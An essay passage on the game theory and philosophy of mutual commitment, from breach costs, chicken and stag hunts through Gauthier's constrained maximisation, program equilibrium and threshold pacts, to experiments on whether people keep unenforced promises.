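In the high-temptation game, if defaulting lowers a party's payoff by 1.5, a party still does better to default when the other complies. When the other defaults, it does better to comply, because there is too little left to gain by defaulting. Each party wants to be the one that defaults while the other complies, a structure that game theorists call chicken. If p is again the probability that the other party complies, a party should comply only if p is below one half. Reassurance does harm here, because the more the north crew trusts its neighbour to comply, the more reason it has to overfish.

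In the high-risk game, the same penalty for defaulting, c, produces a stag hunt, and a party should comply only if it believes the probability p that the other will comply is above one half. Both results follow from the condition that complying is better when c > p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S). The right-hand side is a party's expected gain from defaulting, before the penalty.

The breach cost counts against default by the same amount in every row where it applies, and the other party's default doesn't reduce it. In that sense, even a small breach cost gives a party an independent reason to comply. The fear of complying alone outweighs a cost of 1.5 in the high-risk game, but nothing outweighs a cost of 2.5. At that cost, the north crew should turn for home at ten tonnes in all four cases set out at the start, including the one where the south crew has already landed its twenty.

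### A cost that falls only on those who cheat a complier

Suppose instead that the harbour master fines a crew for overfishing only if its neighbour kept to the quota. If the neighbour complies, the north crew still chooses between R and T − c, so mutual compliance is an equilibrium once c is at least T − R. If the neighbour defaults, the north crew now chooses between S and P, with no fine. P is always greater than S in a prisoner's dilemma, so defaulting is then better however large the fine is. Compliance can therefore never be dominant, and mutual default remains an equilibrium in which neither crew is fined.

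A cost that falls on every defaulter lowers both T, the payoff from defaulting while the other party complies, and P, the payoff when both default. It therefore gives each party an independent reason to comply. A cost that falls only on those who cheat a complier lowers T alone, so the reason it gives is conditional on the other party's compliance.

A conditional fine can still give a party reason to comply when it strongly doubts that the other will. If c exceeds T − R, complying is better when p is above (P − S) / ((c − (T − R)) + (P − S)). With a fine of 2.5 in the high-temptation game, the north crew must be more than two-thirds sure that the south crew will comply. With a fine of 20, the chance only has to be more than one in nineteen. But the threshold never falls to zero, so the fine gives the north crew no reason to comply when the south crew is certain to default.

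The timing of the excuse matters too. The harbour master could fine any crew that exceeds the quota while its neighbour is still within it. The north crew would then be fined if it overfished merely because it had heard about the cannery contract and expected the south crew to overfish. It would therefore have a reason to comply until the south crew actually exceeded the quota.

### Guilt, onlookers and penalties

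The kind of cost a party faces depends on its source. Guilt may come from breaking one's word, or from letting down people who were counting on it. Heller and Sturrock (2017), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, allow for both in a model of two people working on a joint project, and researchers have tried to separate the two in experiments. The south crew's conduct doesn't affect the cost if the north skipper simply hates breaking his word, but it may matter a great deal if he minds only the harm he does. In Heller and Sturrock's joint project, one partner's shortfall harms the other in proportion to the other's own effort, so it doesn't harm a partner who makes no effort. Overfishing, by contrast, does harm a cheat, whose payoff falls from T to P. The north skipper will escape guilt about that harm only if he thinks the south crew deserves it.

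Outsiders can also penalize a crew that breaks its word, for instance by refusing to lend to it. If they excuse retaliation, the penalty is conditional on the other crew's compliance, but to excuse it they have to know who cheated first. When the boats fish out of sight, the bank may learn only that both crews overfished, and refuse to lend to either. Poor information can therefore make the penalty less conditional, but the bank then also penalizes a crew that had good reason to default. If the bank learns nothing, it penalizes neither crew.

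The parties can design formal penalties themselves. Each crew could leave a deposit with the harbour master and lose it if they overfish for any reason. A large enough deposit would give each crew a reason to comply whatever the other does. If the parties also agreed to excuse a crew whose neighbour defaulted, that reason would depend on the neighbour's compliance.

Compensation is an exception to this pattern. Suppose a crew that complies can collect c from a neighbour that defaults, while two defaulters can claim nothing from each other. Against a defaulter, a crew then gets S + c by complying and P by defaulting, so complying is better if c exceeds P − S, just as it is when every defaulter pays. In the high-risk game with c = 2.5, a lone complier gets 1.5, compared with 1 if it had defaulted. The rule excuses default against a defaulter, but the innocent crew still has a reason to comply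 because doing so preserves its claim. This works only if the defaulter can pay, and the silk merchant in *Kingston v. Preston* had good reason to doubt that the other party could.

### Retaliation in later rounds

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can punish default without a harbour master. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann credits the theory of repeated games with explaining trust, loyalty and revenge among parties that care only about their own payoffs. The discount factor, written δ, is what one unit of payoff in the next round is worth now, allowing for impatience and for the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose both parties play Trigger, so that a single default ends compliance for good. A party that goes on complying gets R in every round, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total. If it defaults now, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1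 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

This is one half in the high-temptation game and one third in the high-risk game. The payoff from complying alone, S, does not appear in the condition because a party facing a Trigger player never receives it. S matters when a party isn't sure the other is playing Trigger, because it receives S in the first round if it complies and the other doesn't.

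The formula assumes that each crew discovers a default before the next round. If discovery takes one round longer, the defaulter gets T twice, and δ² must reach the threshold instead of δ. The minimum discount factor then rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 in the high-temptation game and from 0.33 to about 0.58 in the high-risk game. The crews in the bay would therefore gain from landing their fish in public, even if no outsider cared who kept to the quota.

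The future loss works like a breach cost of δ(R − P) / (1 − δ), but it exists only while the other party is still willing to comply. Once the south crew has switched to permanent default, the north crew has no future cooperation to lose, and it gets P each week by defaulting and S by complying. The reason is deliberately conditional, because if the north crew would comply whatever happened, the south crew could overfish every week without retaliation and get 5 a round rather than 3 in the high-temptation game. So when one side has an independent reason to comply, the other side can lose its own reason, unless it also faces some separate cost.

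Here, signing mostly helps the parties agree on the policy. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm telling its only rival, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine", and suppose that this means Trigger. If the firms are patient enough, the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because a firm that planned to cheat would also like its rival to cut output for one period. Aumann's objection therefore applies again, though Farrell and Rabin point out that competition law discourages such talk because it is suspected of working, and that experiments generally support this suspicion.

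### Why stronger promises can produce less

In all these calculations, a larger breach cost either helps or, once it is big enough, makes no difference. In Heller and Sturrock's model, a larger cost can ruin the partnership. Two partners simultaneously announce how much effort each will make, from 0 to 1, and then simultaneously choose their actual efforts. A partner who makes effort x while the other makes effort y gets xy − kx²/2, where k is the cost of effort and lies between 1 and 2. If he promised s, he also loses λ(s − x)²/2 for departing from his promise. The number λ measures his aversion to reneging, and each partner knows the other's λ.

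The best effort level for him is (y + λs) / (k + λ), a weighted average of the most profitable reply to his partner, y/k, and what he promised, s. If λ is zero, he always does slightly less than his partner. Since his partner reasons the same way, both end up doing nothing. If λ is very large, each does almost exactly what he promised, but each does best by promising a little less than the other, so both promise nothing.

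At intermediate levels, each partner's promise is firm enough for the other to believe, but each is still flexible enough to respond by working harder. Each then gains by promising more than the other, so both promise the maximum. For two partners with the same λ, the model gives this result when λ > (k − 1)((k + λ)² − 1). If k is 1.1, λ must be between about 0.03 and 7.8. If k is 1.2, the range shrinks to about 0.18 to 2.4, and if k is 1.25 or more, no value of λ produces this result.

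When one partner has a high λ and the other a low one, and effort is easy enough, the scrupulous partner promises the maximum, and the other adjusts to it and earns more. Heller and Sturrock also show that if people imitate those who do well and can see their partners' λ, a population can settle at the highest λ for which both partners still promise the maximum. Partners at that level make slightly less effort than they promised.

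In this model, a partner's reason to comply depends only partly on what the other does. With k = 1.1 and λ = 1, a partner who promised the maximum makes an effort of about 0.95 if the other makes a full effort. If the other does nothing, he still makes an effort of about 0.48, because breaking his promise entirely would lower his payoff too much.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a large enough c makes compliance dominant. In that case the crews had already signed for the same ten tonnes, and c affected only whether they kept to it. Here each partner chooses his own promise, and someone who knows he will have to keep his word is careful about what he offers. If the partners always kept their promises and could only accept or reject a common figure s, each would get s²(1 − k/2). This rises with s as long as k is below 2, so both would accept the maximum. A single text that takes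 effect only when both have signed it would let them do this, because neither could gain by promising less than the other.

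## Commitments that bind only if others are committed too

An agreement that takes effect only when both crews have signed it establishes what each promises but doesn't ensure that they comply, because a crew can still earn more by overfishing after its neighbour has signed. The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational party could solve this problem by becoming someone who keeps agreements only with people she expects to keep theirs. Game theorists and computer scientists have since designed mechanisms that serve a similar purpose without relying on anyone's character.

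### Keeping faith with those who keep it

Gauthier had been trying to describe the conflict between self-interest and morality when a colleague, Howard Sobel, sketched a matrix and told him that he was talking about the prisoner's dilemma. In 1967 he wrote that considerations of advantage could never by themselves justify accepting a real disadvantage. He withdrew this claim in a 1983 lecture, now online in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), and argued instead that egoism defeats itself. To establish this, he had to show that each egoist does worse for himself than he would with a different outlook. Showing that egoists do badly as a group would not be enough, since any one of them could reply that his own choice was still the best he could make.

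He called that outlook constrained maximisation and developed it in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). It depends on a contrast that Mintoff (1993) sets out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only if keeping it has the highest expected payoff for her. A constrained maximiser estimates how likely the others are to comply and works out what she can expect if she complies too. She complies if this is more than she would get if nobody complied. She leaves what she could gain by cheating out of the comparison.

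Like a cautious team reasoner, she therefore complies in the first prisoner's dilemma, where T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 2 and 1, if she thinks the other party is more likely than not to comply. A straightforward maximiser defaults however likely the other party is to comply.

Her disposition is useful only if other people can detect it. Gauthier's argument is simplest for transparent people, whose intentions everyone can see, but he thought it also worked for people who are merely translucent. To find out how translucent they must be, we can rescale the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1, being exploited 0, mutual compliance u'' and mutual default u'. People meet at random, and a share r of them are constrained maximisers. Let p now stand for the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and comply. If they don't recognise each other, both default. Let q be the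 chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for someone like herself, complies, and is exploited.

Everyone gets u' except in these special meetings. A constrained maximiser has a chance rp of gaining u'' − u' and a chance (1 − r)q of falling from u' to 0, so she can expect

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximiser gets u' unless he exploits somebody, which has a chance rq and gains him 1 − u'. He can expect

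u' + rq(1 − u').

The first amount is larger if rp(u'' − u') exceeds rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'. Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from complying together. The second reflects the loss from living among cheats, which rises as constrained maximisers become rarer. Subtracting 1 from each payoff in the first prisoner's dilemma and dividing by 3 gives u' = 1/3 and u'' = 2/3. The first term is then 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, p/q must exceed 3, so they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a cheat. If only a tenth are, p/q must exceed 11.

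Suppose everyone judges a stranger's character correctly with the same probability t, independently of what the stranger makes of them. Then p is t² and q is 1 − t, and with r at one half, p/q passes 3 when t is about 0.79. This calculation omits meetings in which one constrained maximiser recognises another who takes her for a cheat, so that she complies and he defaults. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) revised Gauthier's argument to allow for such accidental exploitation. Each of the two is equally likely to get 0 or 1, and the average of one half is better than the third they would get from mutual default. Counting these meetings therefore helps Gauthier in this example, lowering the required t to exactly 0.75.

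Franssen's more damaging main objection is that the reasoning applies only to one actor joining a population that simply follows rules. The formula takes r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, their choices determine r. With p/q at 5, constrained maximisation is advantageous only if more than a quarter of the population have adopted it. Choosing a disposition is therefore also a stag hunt, in which the first person to adopt constrained maximisation among straightforward maximisers would gain nothing and would sometimes fall victim to the others.

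Even where the disposition is advantageous, it does not give the north crew an independent reason to comply. A constrained maximiser on the north boat resists the temptation to keep fishing and turns for home at ten tonnes if she thinks it more likely than not that the south crew is complying. She fishes on once she hears of the cannery contract or sees the twenty tonnes on the quay, because she no longer trusts the south crew to comply.

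### The toxin puzzle

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out Gauthier's argument in two steps. It is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the best payoff that people can get in practice, and once someone has acquired it, it is rational to act on it. The second step is more vulnerable. When the north crew has ten tonnes in the hold, the south crew has already decided to comply because of the north crew's good character. If the crews will never deal with each other again, nothing the north crew does this afternoon will change what the south crew does, and the north crew would still profit from the extra fish.

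The philosopher Gregory Kavka isolated the difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a machine detects the intention, the money will be in his account hours before he is due to drink, and he can keep it without drinking. He may not give himself another reason to drink, such as by making a bet or hiring someone to punish him for refusing.

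By the afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make him ill. He can see this in advance, so it is hard to see how he could sincerely intend at midnight to drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because it would be useful to have, if they expect to have no reason to carry it out. The same may be true of a disposition to comply. The south crew's restraint is like the million dollars, since it goes to a crew that intends to keep its word, whether or not that crew later does.

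Gauthier answers that we should assess the plan as a whole. A man who plans to drink and then drinks ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither. Gauthier holds that if it was rational to adopt the plan, it is rational to carry it out. He later added that someone should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. If the south crew has kept to its quota, the north crew gets 3 by keeping its word, more than the 2 it could have expected without an agreement. If the south crew has cheated, the north crew gets 1 by keeping its word, so the plan no longer gives it a reason to comply.

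Critics can accept all this about plans and still ask what reason the man has to take the drink. An offer of a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat would give him a reason to make himself believe it, perhaps by hypnosis, but no evidence that it was true. Gauthier could reply that intentions differ from beliefs because their purpose is to guide action, but that doesn't show that every intention worth having is worth acting on.

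This criticism does not undermine the first step. A party whose plans others can read may well do better if something ensures that it carries them out. If its reasons at the time of action will not ensure this, it has grounds to look for a mechanism that will.

### Conditions on acts and conditions on programs

The philosopher Peter Danielson asked what kind of agent someone should build, rather than what a party should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his agents are computer programs that can read and run one another. A program runs as written when the time comes to comply, so its designer need only show that it was a good program to build. Danielson wrote one that approximates constrained maximisation, complying if the other program would comply in return. Another, which he called reciprocal cooperation, also checks that the other program would respond to a default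 by defaulting. It therefore defaults against programs that comply with everybody, and gets T from them, while the constrained maximiser gets R.

One conditional commitment is enough to solve a prisoner's dilemma, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. If the north crew can bind itself to comply if and only if the south crew does, the south crew gets 3 by complying and 2 by defaulting, so it complies. The condition is harder to write when both sides commit this way. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, imagine two people who each decide to go on holiday if the other goes and to stay at home if the other stays. Their decisions are consistent with both going and with both staying, just as mutual default honoured the two conditional promises in the bay. If one decides to do the same as the other, and the other decides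 to do the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both decisions. Two programs written this way might run for ever without choosing anything.

Nigel Howard, who studied conditional strategies in the 1970s, avoided the circularity by putting them on different levels. The first party's strategy can depend on what the second party does, while the second party's strategy can depend on the first party's strategy. Suppose the south crew's strategy is to imitate the north crew, and the north crew complies only if the south crew has that strategy. Both then comply, and neither can gain by changing. But somebody has to decide which crew will imitate and which will respond to imitation.

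Bastianello and Ismail keep the two sides equal and add a rule for reading their strategies together. If several outcomes fit both strategies and one of them is at least as good for everybody as each of the others, that one takes effect. If no outcome qualifies, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. Under this rule, two crews that each promise only to match the other have to comply, since both prefer a payoff of 3 to one of 2. The harbour master could apply the rule if both crews gave him their promises and he controlled their boats, but two skippers at sea, each waiting to see what the other does, would still be stuck.

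The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz made the condition refer to the other side's commitment instead of its act. In his *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each party submits a program, the programs read each other, and each then chooses its party's action. The simplest program that works in a prisoner's dilemma, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, credit to McAfee, has this form:

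1. Read the text of the other party's program.
2. If it is identical to the text of this program, comply.
3. Otherwise, default.

The first line reads the other party's commitment before either party has complied or defaulted. The second compares two strings of characters without running the other program or predicting what it will do, so two copies cannot send each other into an endless loop. The third line imposes the penalty by defaulting against a party that submits anything else, even a program that always complies. That party then gets at most 2.

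The table gives the north crew's payoff for three programs it might submit. "Twin" is the program above.

| North crew's program | South submits Twin | South always defaults | South always complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Always default | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Always comply | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If both crews submit Twin, neither can gain by submitting something else, so mutual compliance is a Nash equilibrium of a game played only once. The crews also can't both satisfy the program by doing nothing. When each commitment is conditional on the other crew's action, each crew's action depends on the other's, and there may be one pair of actions that meets both conditions, two or none. When each commitment is conditional on the other crew's program, each action depends on a text that is already fixed, so there is exactly one result, provided that both programs finish running. For two copies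 of Twin, that result is mutual compliance.

A mechanical device could do something similar. Suppose the harbour master offers each boat a hatch that locks once there are ten tonnes in the hold, but works only if the other boat has the same hatch. A crew that accepts while its neighbour refuses can fish as freely as before. If both accept, both hatches lock at ten tonnes, and the two cannot keep each other open.

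### Programs that look for a proof

If the south crew's programmer adds a comment to Twin or renames a variable, the two crews' texts no longer match, and both crews default even though their programs are the same in every way that matters. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014) proposed programs that respond to what the other program can be shown to do, however it is written. One of them, FairBot, complies if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will comply with it, and defaults otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot by defaulting while FairBot complies.

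When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, as the two holidaymakers were. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that both comply. Let X be the statement that both FairBots comply. If X had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other complies, and so would comply itself, making X true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement. X therefore has a proof, so both programs find the proof they need and comply.

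In Scanlon's Principle F, an expectation and an obligation presupposed each other, and that circle was consistent with either compliance or default. With two FairBots, it follows logically that both comply, even if their programmers used different languages and never spoke to each other. FairBot also complies with a program that complies with everybody, though it would gain by defaulting. PrudentBot, from the same paper, complies only if it can also prove that the other program would default against one that always defaults. It therefore complies with FairBot and with copies of itself, but takes advantage of the program that complies with everybody, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperation does.

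These programs search through infinitely many proofs, which no real machine can do. Andrew Critch later proved a version of the result for programs that stop after a fixed amount of searching. His version still requires each side to have the other's full program.

### Good bargains, bad ones and none

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, asked what two parties could achieve with conditional commitment devices of any kind. As Bastianello and Ismail explain, they chose devices that avoid the circles and double solutions that afflict conditions on acts. Their theorem says, roughly, that the parties can reach in equilibrium any pair of payoffs that they could produce by acting together, with the help of a coin toss if necessary, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. ("Folk theorem" is game theorists'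 name for results of this shape, because the first of them circulated before anyone published it.)

Mutual compliance meets this test in the bay, but so do much less attractive arrangements. Suppose the north crew's device offers a lottery in which both crews comply with a 60 per cent chance, and otherwise only the south crew does. The north crew can expect 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, and the south crew 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. If the south crew refuses, the device defaults and the south crew gets no more than 2. It therefore does better to accept, even though it will sometimes keep to the quota while the north crew overfishes. Dafoe and colleagues observe that conditional commitments can support precise threats as well as precise promises, and this device contains both.

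Mutual default is also an equilibrium. As the table shows, a crew that expects its neighbour to submit a program that always defaults gains nothing by submitting Twin. It loses nothing either, which is an improvement on the stag hunt, where a party loses by complying alone. But a crew that has to pay for its hatch might not fit one if it expects its neighbour to refuse.

Parties that are eager to commit can also fail to coordinate. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two people who let their programs choose a time to meet. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the programs pick different slots, nobody gets anything. Each person suspects that the other's program will pick its owner's favourite slot unless it faces a program that never changes its pick. Each therefore submits a program that always picks their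 own favourite slot, and the two never meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose to remedy this by letting programs renegotiate. Each program works out what the two would do by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs contain the same rule for improving on it, they follow that rule, which in this case could send them to the third slot. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions about their beliefs, parties will always be willing to use some program of this kind. One assumption is that neither party expects the other to treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

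With more than two parties, a device that deters each from deviating alone may not be enough. Bastianello and Ismail note that with four or more players, conditional strategies can support every possible outcome, because anyone who deviates alone brings the worst payoff on everybody. They therefore look for outcomes where no group could profit by deviating together. A coin game in Gauthier's Tanner Lectures on Human Values shows why groups matter. If three players all show heads, each wins a dollar, and none can gain by switching alone. But if two switch to tails together, they take the third player's winnings and get $1.50 each. Three villages with locks on their hatches to stop any one of them from cheating alone could have the same problem if two of them shared a key.

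All these results depend on two conditions that are hard to meet outside a computer. First, the parties must be able to read each other's commitments exactly. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume this, and describe their setting as idealised. A north skipper who says "I comply with people like me" has not shown the south crew a program. Second, the commitments must be irrevocable, so that the program that acts is the one that was read. If the south crew can show the north crew a copy of Twin and then replace it with a program that always defaults, the north crew's program will comply and get 1.

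### How many have to sign

Dafoe and colleagues call a commitment device unilateral if one party can operate it alone, as with burning one's boats, and multilateral if it needs several parties' consent, as a contract does. They add that a set of unilateral commitments, each conditional on the others, can amount to one unconditional multilateral commitment. Ten parties could build such a set by each declaring that they are bound once enough of the others have made the same declaration. Whether the declarations bind anyone then depends on how many are required.

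Suppose that when any one of ten villages complies, it loses 3 and every village, including that one, gains 1. Complying then leaves a village 3 − 1 = 2 worse off than defaulting, whatever the others do. If all ten comply, each gets 10 − 3 = 7, and if none do, each gets 0.

Now suppose the villages can sign a pact that does bind its signatories, but only if all ten sign. If any other village refuses, a village gets nothing whether it signs or not. If the other nine sign, it gets 7 by signing and nothing by refusing. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, because it is never worse than refusing and is better when the other nine sign. A village does not need to trust the others to sign, because it loses nothing by signing if they don't.

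Suppose instead that the pact binds its signatories as soon as six have signed. When exactly six sign, each of them gets 6 − 3 = 3 and each of the four outsiders gets 6. No signatory would withdraw, because that would end the pact and leave it with nothing. An outsider that joined would get 7 − 3 = 4 instead of 6, so it stays out. If seven had signed, any of them could raise its payoff from 4 to 6 by leaving. So whenever the pact takes effect in equilibrium, exactly six villages have signed it, and each of them would have been better off as one of the four outsiders.

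| Signatures required | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for ten villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 42 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 56 |
| 10 | 7 | No outsiders | 70 |

Requiring all ten villages to sign gives each one a veto, which is a drawback even though the bottom of the table looks better than the top. If each village is 95 per cent likely to sign, the chance that all ten do is about 60 per cent, the same as the chance of a season without a default. Requiring only nine signatures raises the chance of enough willing villages to about 91 per cent, but it also gives each village a reason to hope that it will be the one left out. If two villages have already refused to sign a pact that needs all ten, or six have refused one that needs only six, no single village can bring the pact into force by changing its mind.

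This argument assumes that the pact is binding. If the villages merely sign a declaration, each signatory still gains 2 by defaulting, with or without a threshold. The threshold keeps a village from being the only one bound by the pact, but compliance depends on whatever enforces it. The villages could try to use the threshold to secure compliance too, by each undertaking to comply only while at least nine others do. But each commitment would then again be conditional on the others' acts, and all ten villages could honour it by doing nothing.

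### Thresholds in American elections and climate policy

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States is an example of a commitment with a threshold. Each state chooses its share of the 538 electors who elect the president, and most states give all of theirs to the winner of the state's vote. States that join the compact pass a law giving their electors to the winner of the national vote, but the law takes effect only when the members together have 270 electors, a majority. A state that switched alone might give its electors to a candidate its own voters had rejected, without ensuring that the winner of the national vote became president.

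The threshold matters more here than it did for the villages, because members with 270 electors can determine the result whatever the other states do. A member could still try to leave when it saw which candidate was ahead, so under the compact a state that withdraws in the last six months of a presidential term remains bound until the next president has taken office. The mine-ban treaty also delays withdrawal until the greatest temptation to leave has passed.

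Climate negotiators have made looser conditional offers. Before the Copenhagen conference of 2009, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent from their 1990 level by 2020, and offered 30 per cent if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts. It never adopted the higher target. The condition referred to commitments, as Tennenholtz's programs do, but nobody could have computed whether it was met, because governments disagree about which cuts are comparable. A single carbon price is much easier to compare than a list of national plans, and Peter Cramton and colleagues (2017), in *Global Carbon Pricing*, favoured one that each country would accept on condition that the others accepted it too.

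DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries could write the conditions into their laws, with each bill stating which policies would bind the country given the terms of the other countries' bills. Suppose two parliaments each pass an act that imposes a carbon price from the day the other passes an act in the same words. The second vote brings both prices into force, and neither government can say it is waiting for the other to act. If each act instead took effect when the other country's emissions fell, both prices might never come into force. Even under the first version, either parliament can repeal its act after an election.

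### Whether the crew still has a choice

A device of this kind gives a party a reason to commit itself. The north crew should fit its hatch because the south crew's hatch will work only if the north crew fits one too. This reason is conditional, since it disappears if the south crew is certain to refuse. Once both hatches are in place, the condition is permanently met, and the north boat's behaviour no longer depends on what the south crew does. Even if the south crew saws through its lock in the third week, the north crew's hatch still closes at ten tonnes.

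But it would be misleading to say that the north crew now has an independent reason to comply. Odysseus stayed on his ship because he was tied to the mast, not because he had found a better reason to resist the Sirens. Mintoff uses the same example to explain that the parties in Gauthier's problem have no rope, so Gauthier has to show that it is rational to comply without one. A hatch that cannot be opened leaves the skipper nothing to decide, so Gauthier's argument is not needed.

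Dafoe and colleagues distinguish hard devices, which remove options, from soft ones, which change the incentives for choosing them. A deposit left with the harbour master is a soft device, because the skipper can still keep fishing and lose it. A program that pays out the deposit automatically makes the penalty more certain, but gives the skipper the same kind of reason to comply.

The difference between a device and a promise shows when the device fails. Suppose the north crew's hatch jams open while the south crew's still works. If only the hatch held the north crew to ten tonnes, the skipper has no more reason to stop there than he had before the harbour master fitted it. If he also promised the south crew to keep to that limit when they agreed to the hatches, he may still owe it to them to stop, even with his hatch broken.

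## Experiments on whether people keep mutual promises

The skipper whose hatch has jammed may still owe it to the south crew to stop at ten tonnes. Experimenters can test whether people in his position do stop by letting strangers make unenforced promises that cost money to keep. The results can show both people's motives and what they understand by an agreement. If nearly everyone takes "ten tonnes each" to mean "unless you go over", then the skippers probably gave each other only that conditional assurance.

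### Talk and promises in groups

In many early experiments, each member of a group received some money and could keep it or give it up. Giving it up benefited the others by more than it cost the giver. Keeping the money was the dominant choice, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but people gave more often if they could talk first. David Sally reviewed 35 years of such studies in 1995 and found that communication was the strongest predictor of cooperation.

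Talking lets people make promises, but it may also make them care more about the group. John Orbell, Robyn Dawes and Alphons van de Kragt studied promises in particular, in experiments from 1988 and in *The Limits of Multilateral Promising* (1990). They found that promises predicted compliance only in groups where everyone had promised. It looks as though each person feels bound once all the others have promised too.

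Unanimous groups might comply more often even if the promises influence nobody, because only people who already mean to comply may be willing to promise. Everyone in a unanimous group would then comply, and every other group would contain at least one defaulter. But if this were the explanation, people who promised should also have complied more often than those who did not in groups where somebody held out, and Orbell and his colleagues did not find that they did. A holdout may have convinced the others that they were no longer bound, or that too few people would give.

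*The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect*, a table on a University of Oregon website, lists results from groups whose gifts could benefit either their own members or another group. Members of some groups were mistaken about who would benefit when they weighed their options.

| Who members thought would benefit | Who did benefit | Gave without discussion | Gave after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | Own group | 37% | 79% |
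| Own group | Another group | 30% | 59% |
| Another group | Own group | 45% | 32% |
| Another group | Another group | 20% | 30% |

Discussion raised giving by 42 percentage points when the money stayed in the group and by only 10 when it went to strangers, so loyalty clearly matters. But loyalty alone doesn't explain the two middle rows. After discussion, people gave more often to strangers than to their own group if they had believed while talking that their own group would benefit. If they knew where the money would go when they made their choice, they were probably carrying out something they had settled during the discussion.

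Norbert Kerr and Cynthia Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) tried to separate loyalty to the group from commitment as explanations by varying how much a member's contribution would help the group. People who give out of loyalty should care about this more than people who give because they said they would. Discussion raised cooperation even when a contribution would achieve little, which favours commitment. *Encouraging cooperation*, a later study of prisoner's dilemmas, likewise found that merely sorting people into groups had a rather weak effect. But people in that study also cooperated more after discussing an unrelated task that they had to coordinate on, even though they had not discussed the dilemma. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, add that people who talk face to face may be able to tell who is cooperative, which is the skill that Gauthier's constrained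 maximisers need.

Members of all these groups choose without knowing what the others will do, which is the second of the four cases. Experimenters had to remove the conversation to isolate the effect of a promise.

### A promise to someone who promises nothing

In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) offered online workers a choice between 5 cents outright and 15 cents in return for a promise to give 5 back at the end of the survey. The workers knew they would face no penalty for keeping it all. Of those who typed "I promise" and took the 15 cents, 95 per cent gave back at least 5. The figure was 74 per cent among workers the researchers only asked to return the money, and 33 per cent among those who could return it if they liked.

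The gap between the groups remains even if every worker who declined the larger sum would have broken the promise. About 84 per cent of the first group accepted, and roughly 80 per cent of the whole group, including those who declined, promised and paid. The equivalent figure for the group that was free to choose is about 31 per cent. With larger sums (50 cents outright, or $2 with $1 to return), 89 per cent of promisors still paid. Across three studies with 4,453 participants, between 61 and 98 per cent of people kept their promises.

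Most people therefore don't need a return promise or fear of punishment to keep a promise that costs little to keep. But other people don't expect this of them. When Woike and Kanngiesser paid a new group to guess how many workers had kept the typed promise, the average guess was 58 per cent, while the actual figure was 95 per cent. In a stag hunt with a threshold of three quarters, a party with that estimate would default even though their partner was almost certain to comply.

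### Guilt and the wish to keep one's word

People might keep promises because they dislike breaking their word, or because they dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg argued for the second explanation in 2006. They proposed that a promisor knows his promise has led the other person to expect compliance, and would feel guilty about letting that person down. In their experiment, people who promised complied more often and thought their partners expected more of them. But the first explanation predicts the same pattern, since someone who means to keep his word will naturally think others expect him to.

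Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two by switching partners. In Jena, 192 students played a game in which one of two people, the chooser, decides what both receive. The chooser can either take €14 and leave the recipient nothing, or take €10 and have a die rolled, which gives the recipient €12 unless it comes up one. A recipient who gets nothing therefore can't be certain whether the chooser had the die rolled. The students exchanged messages before they learned who would choose, and 79 per cent of messages contained a promise to roll.

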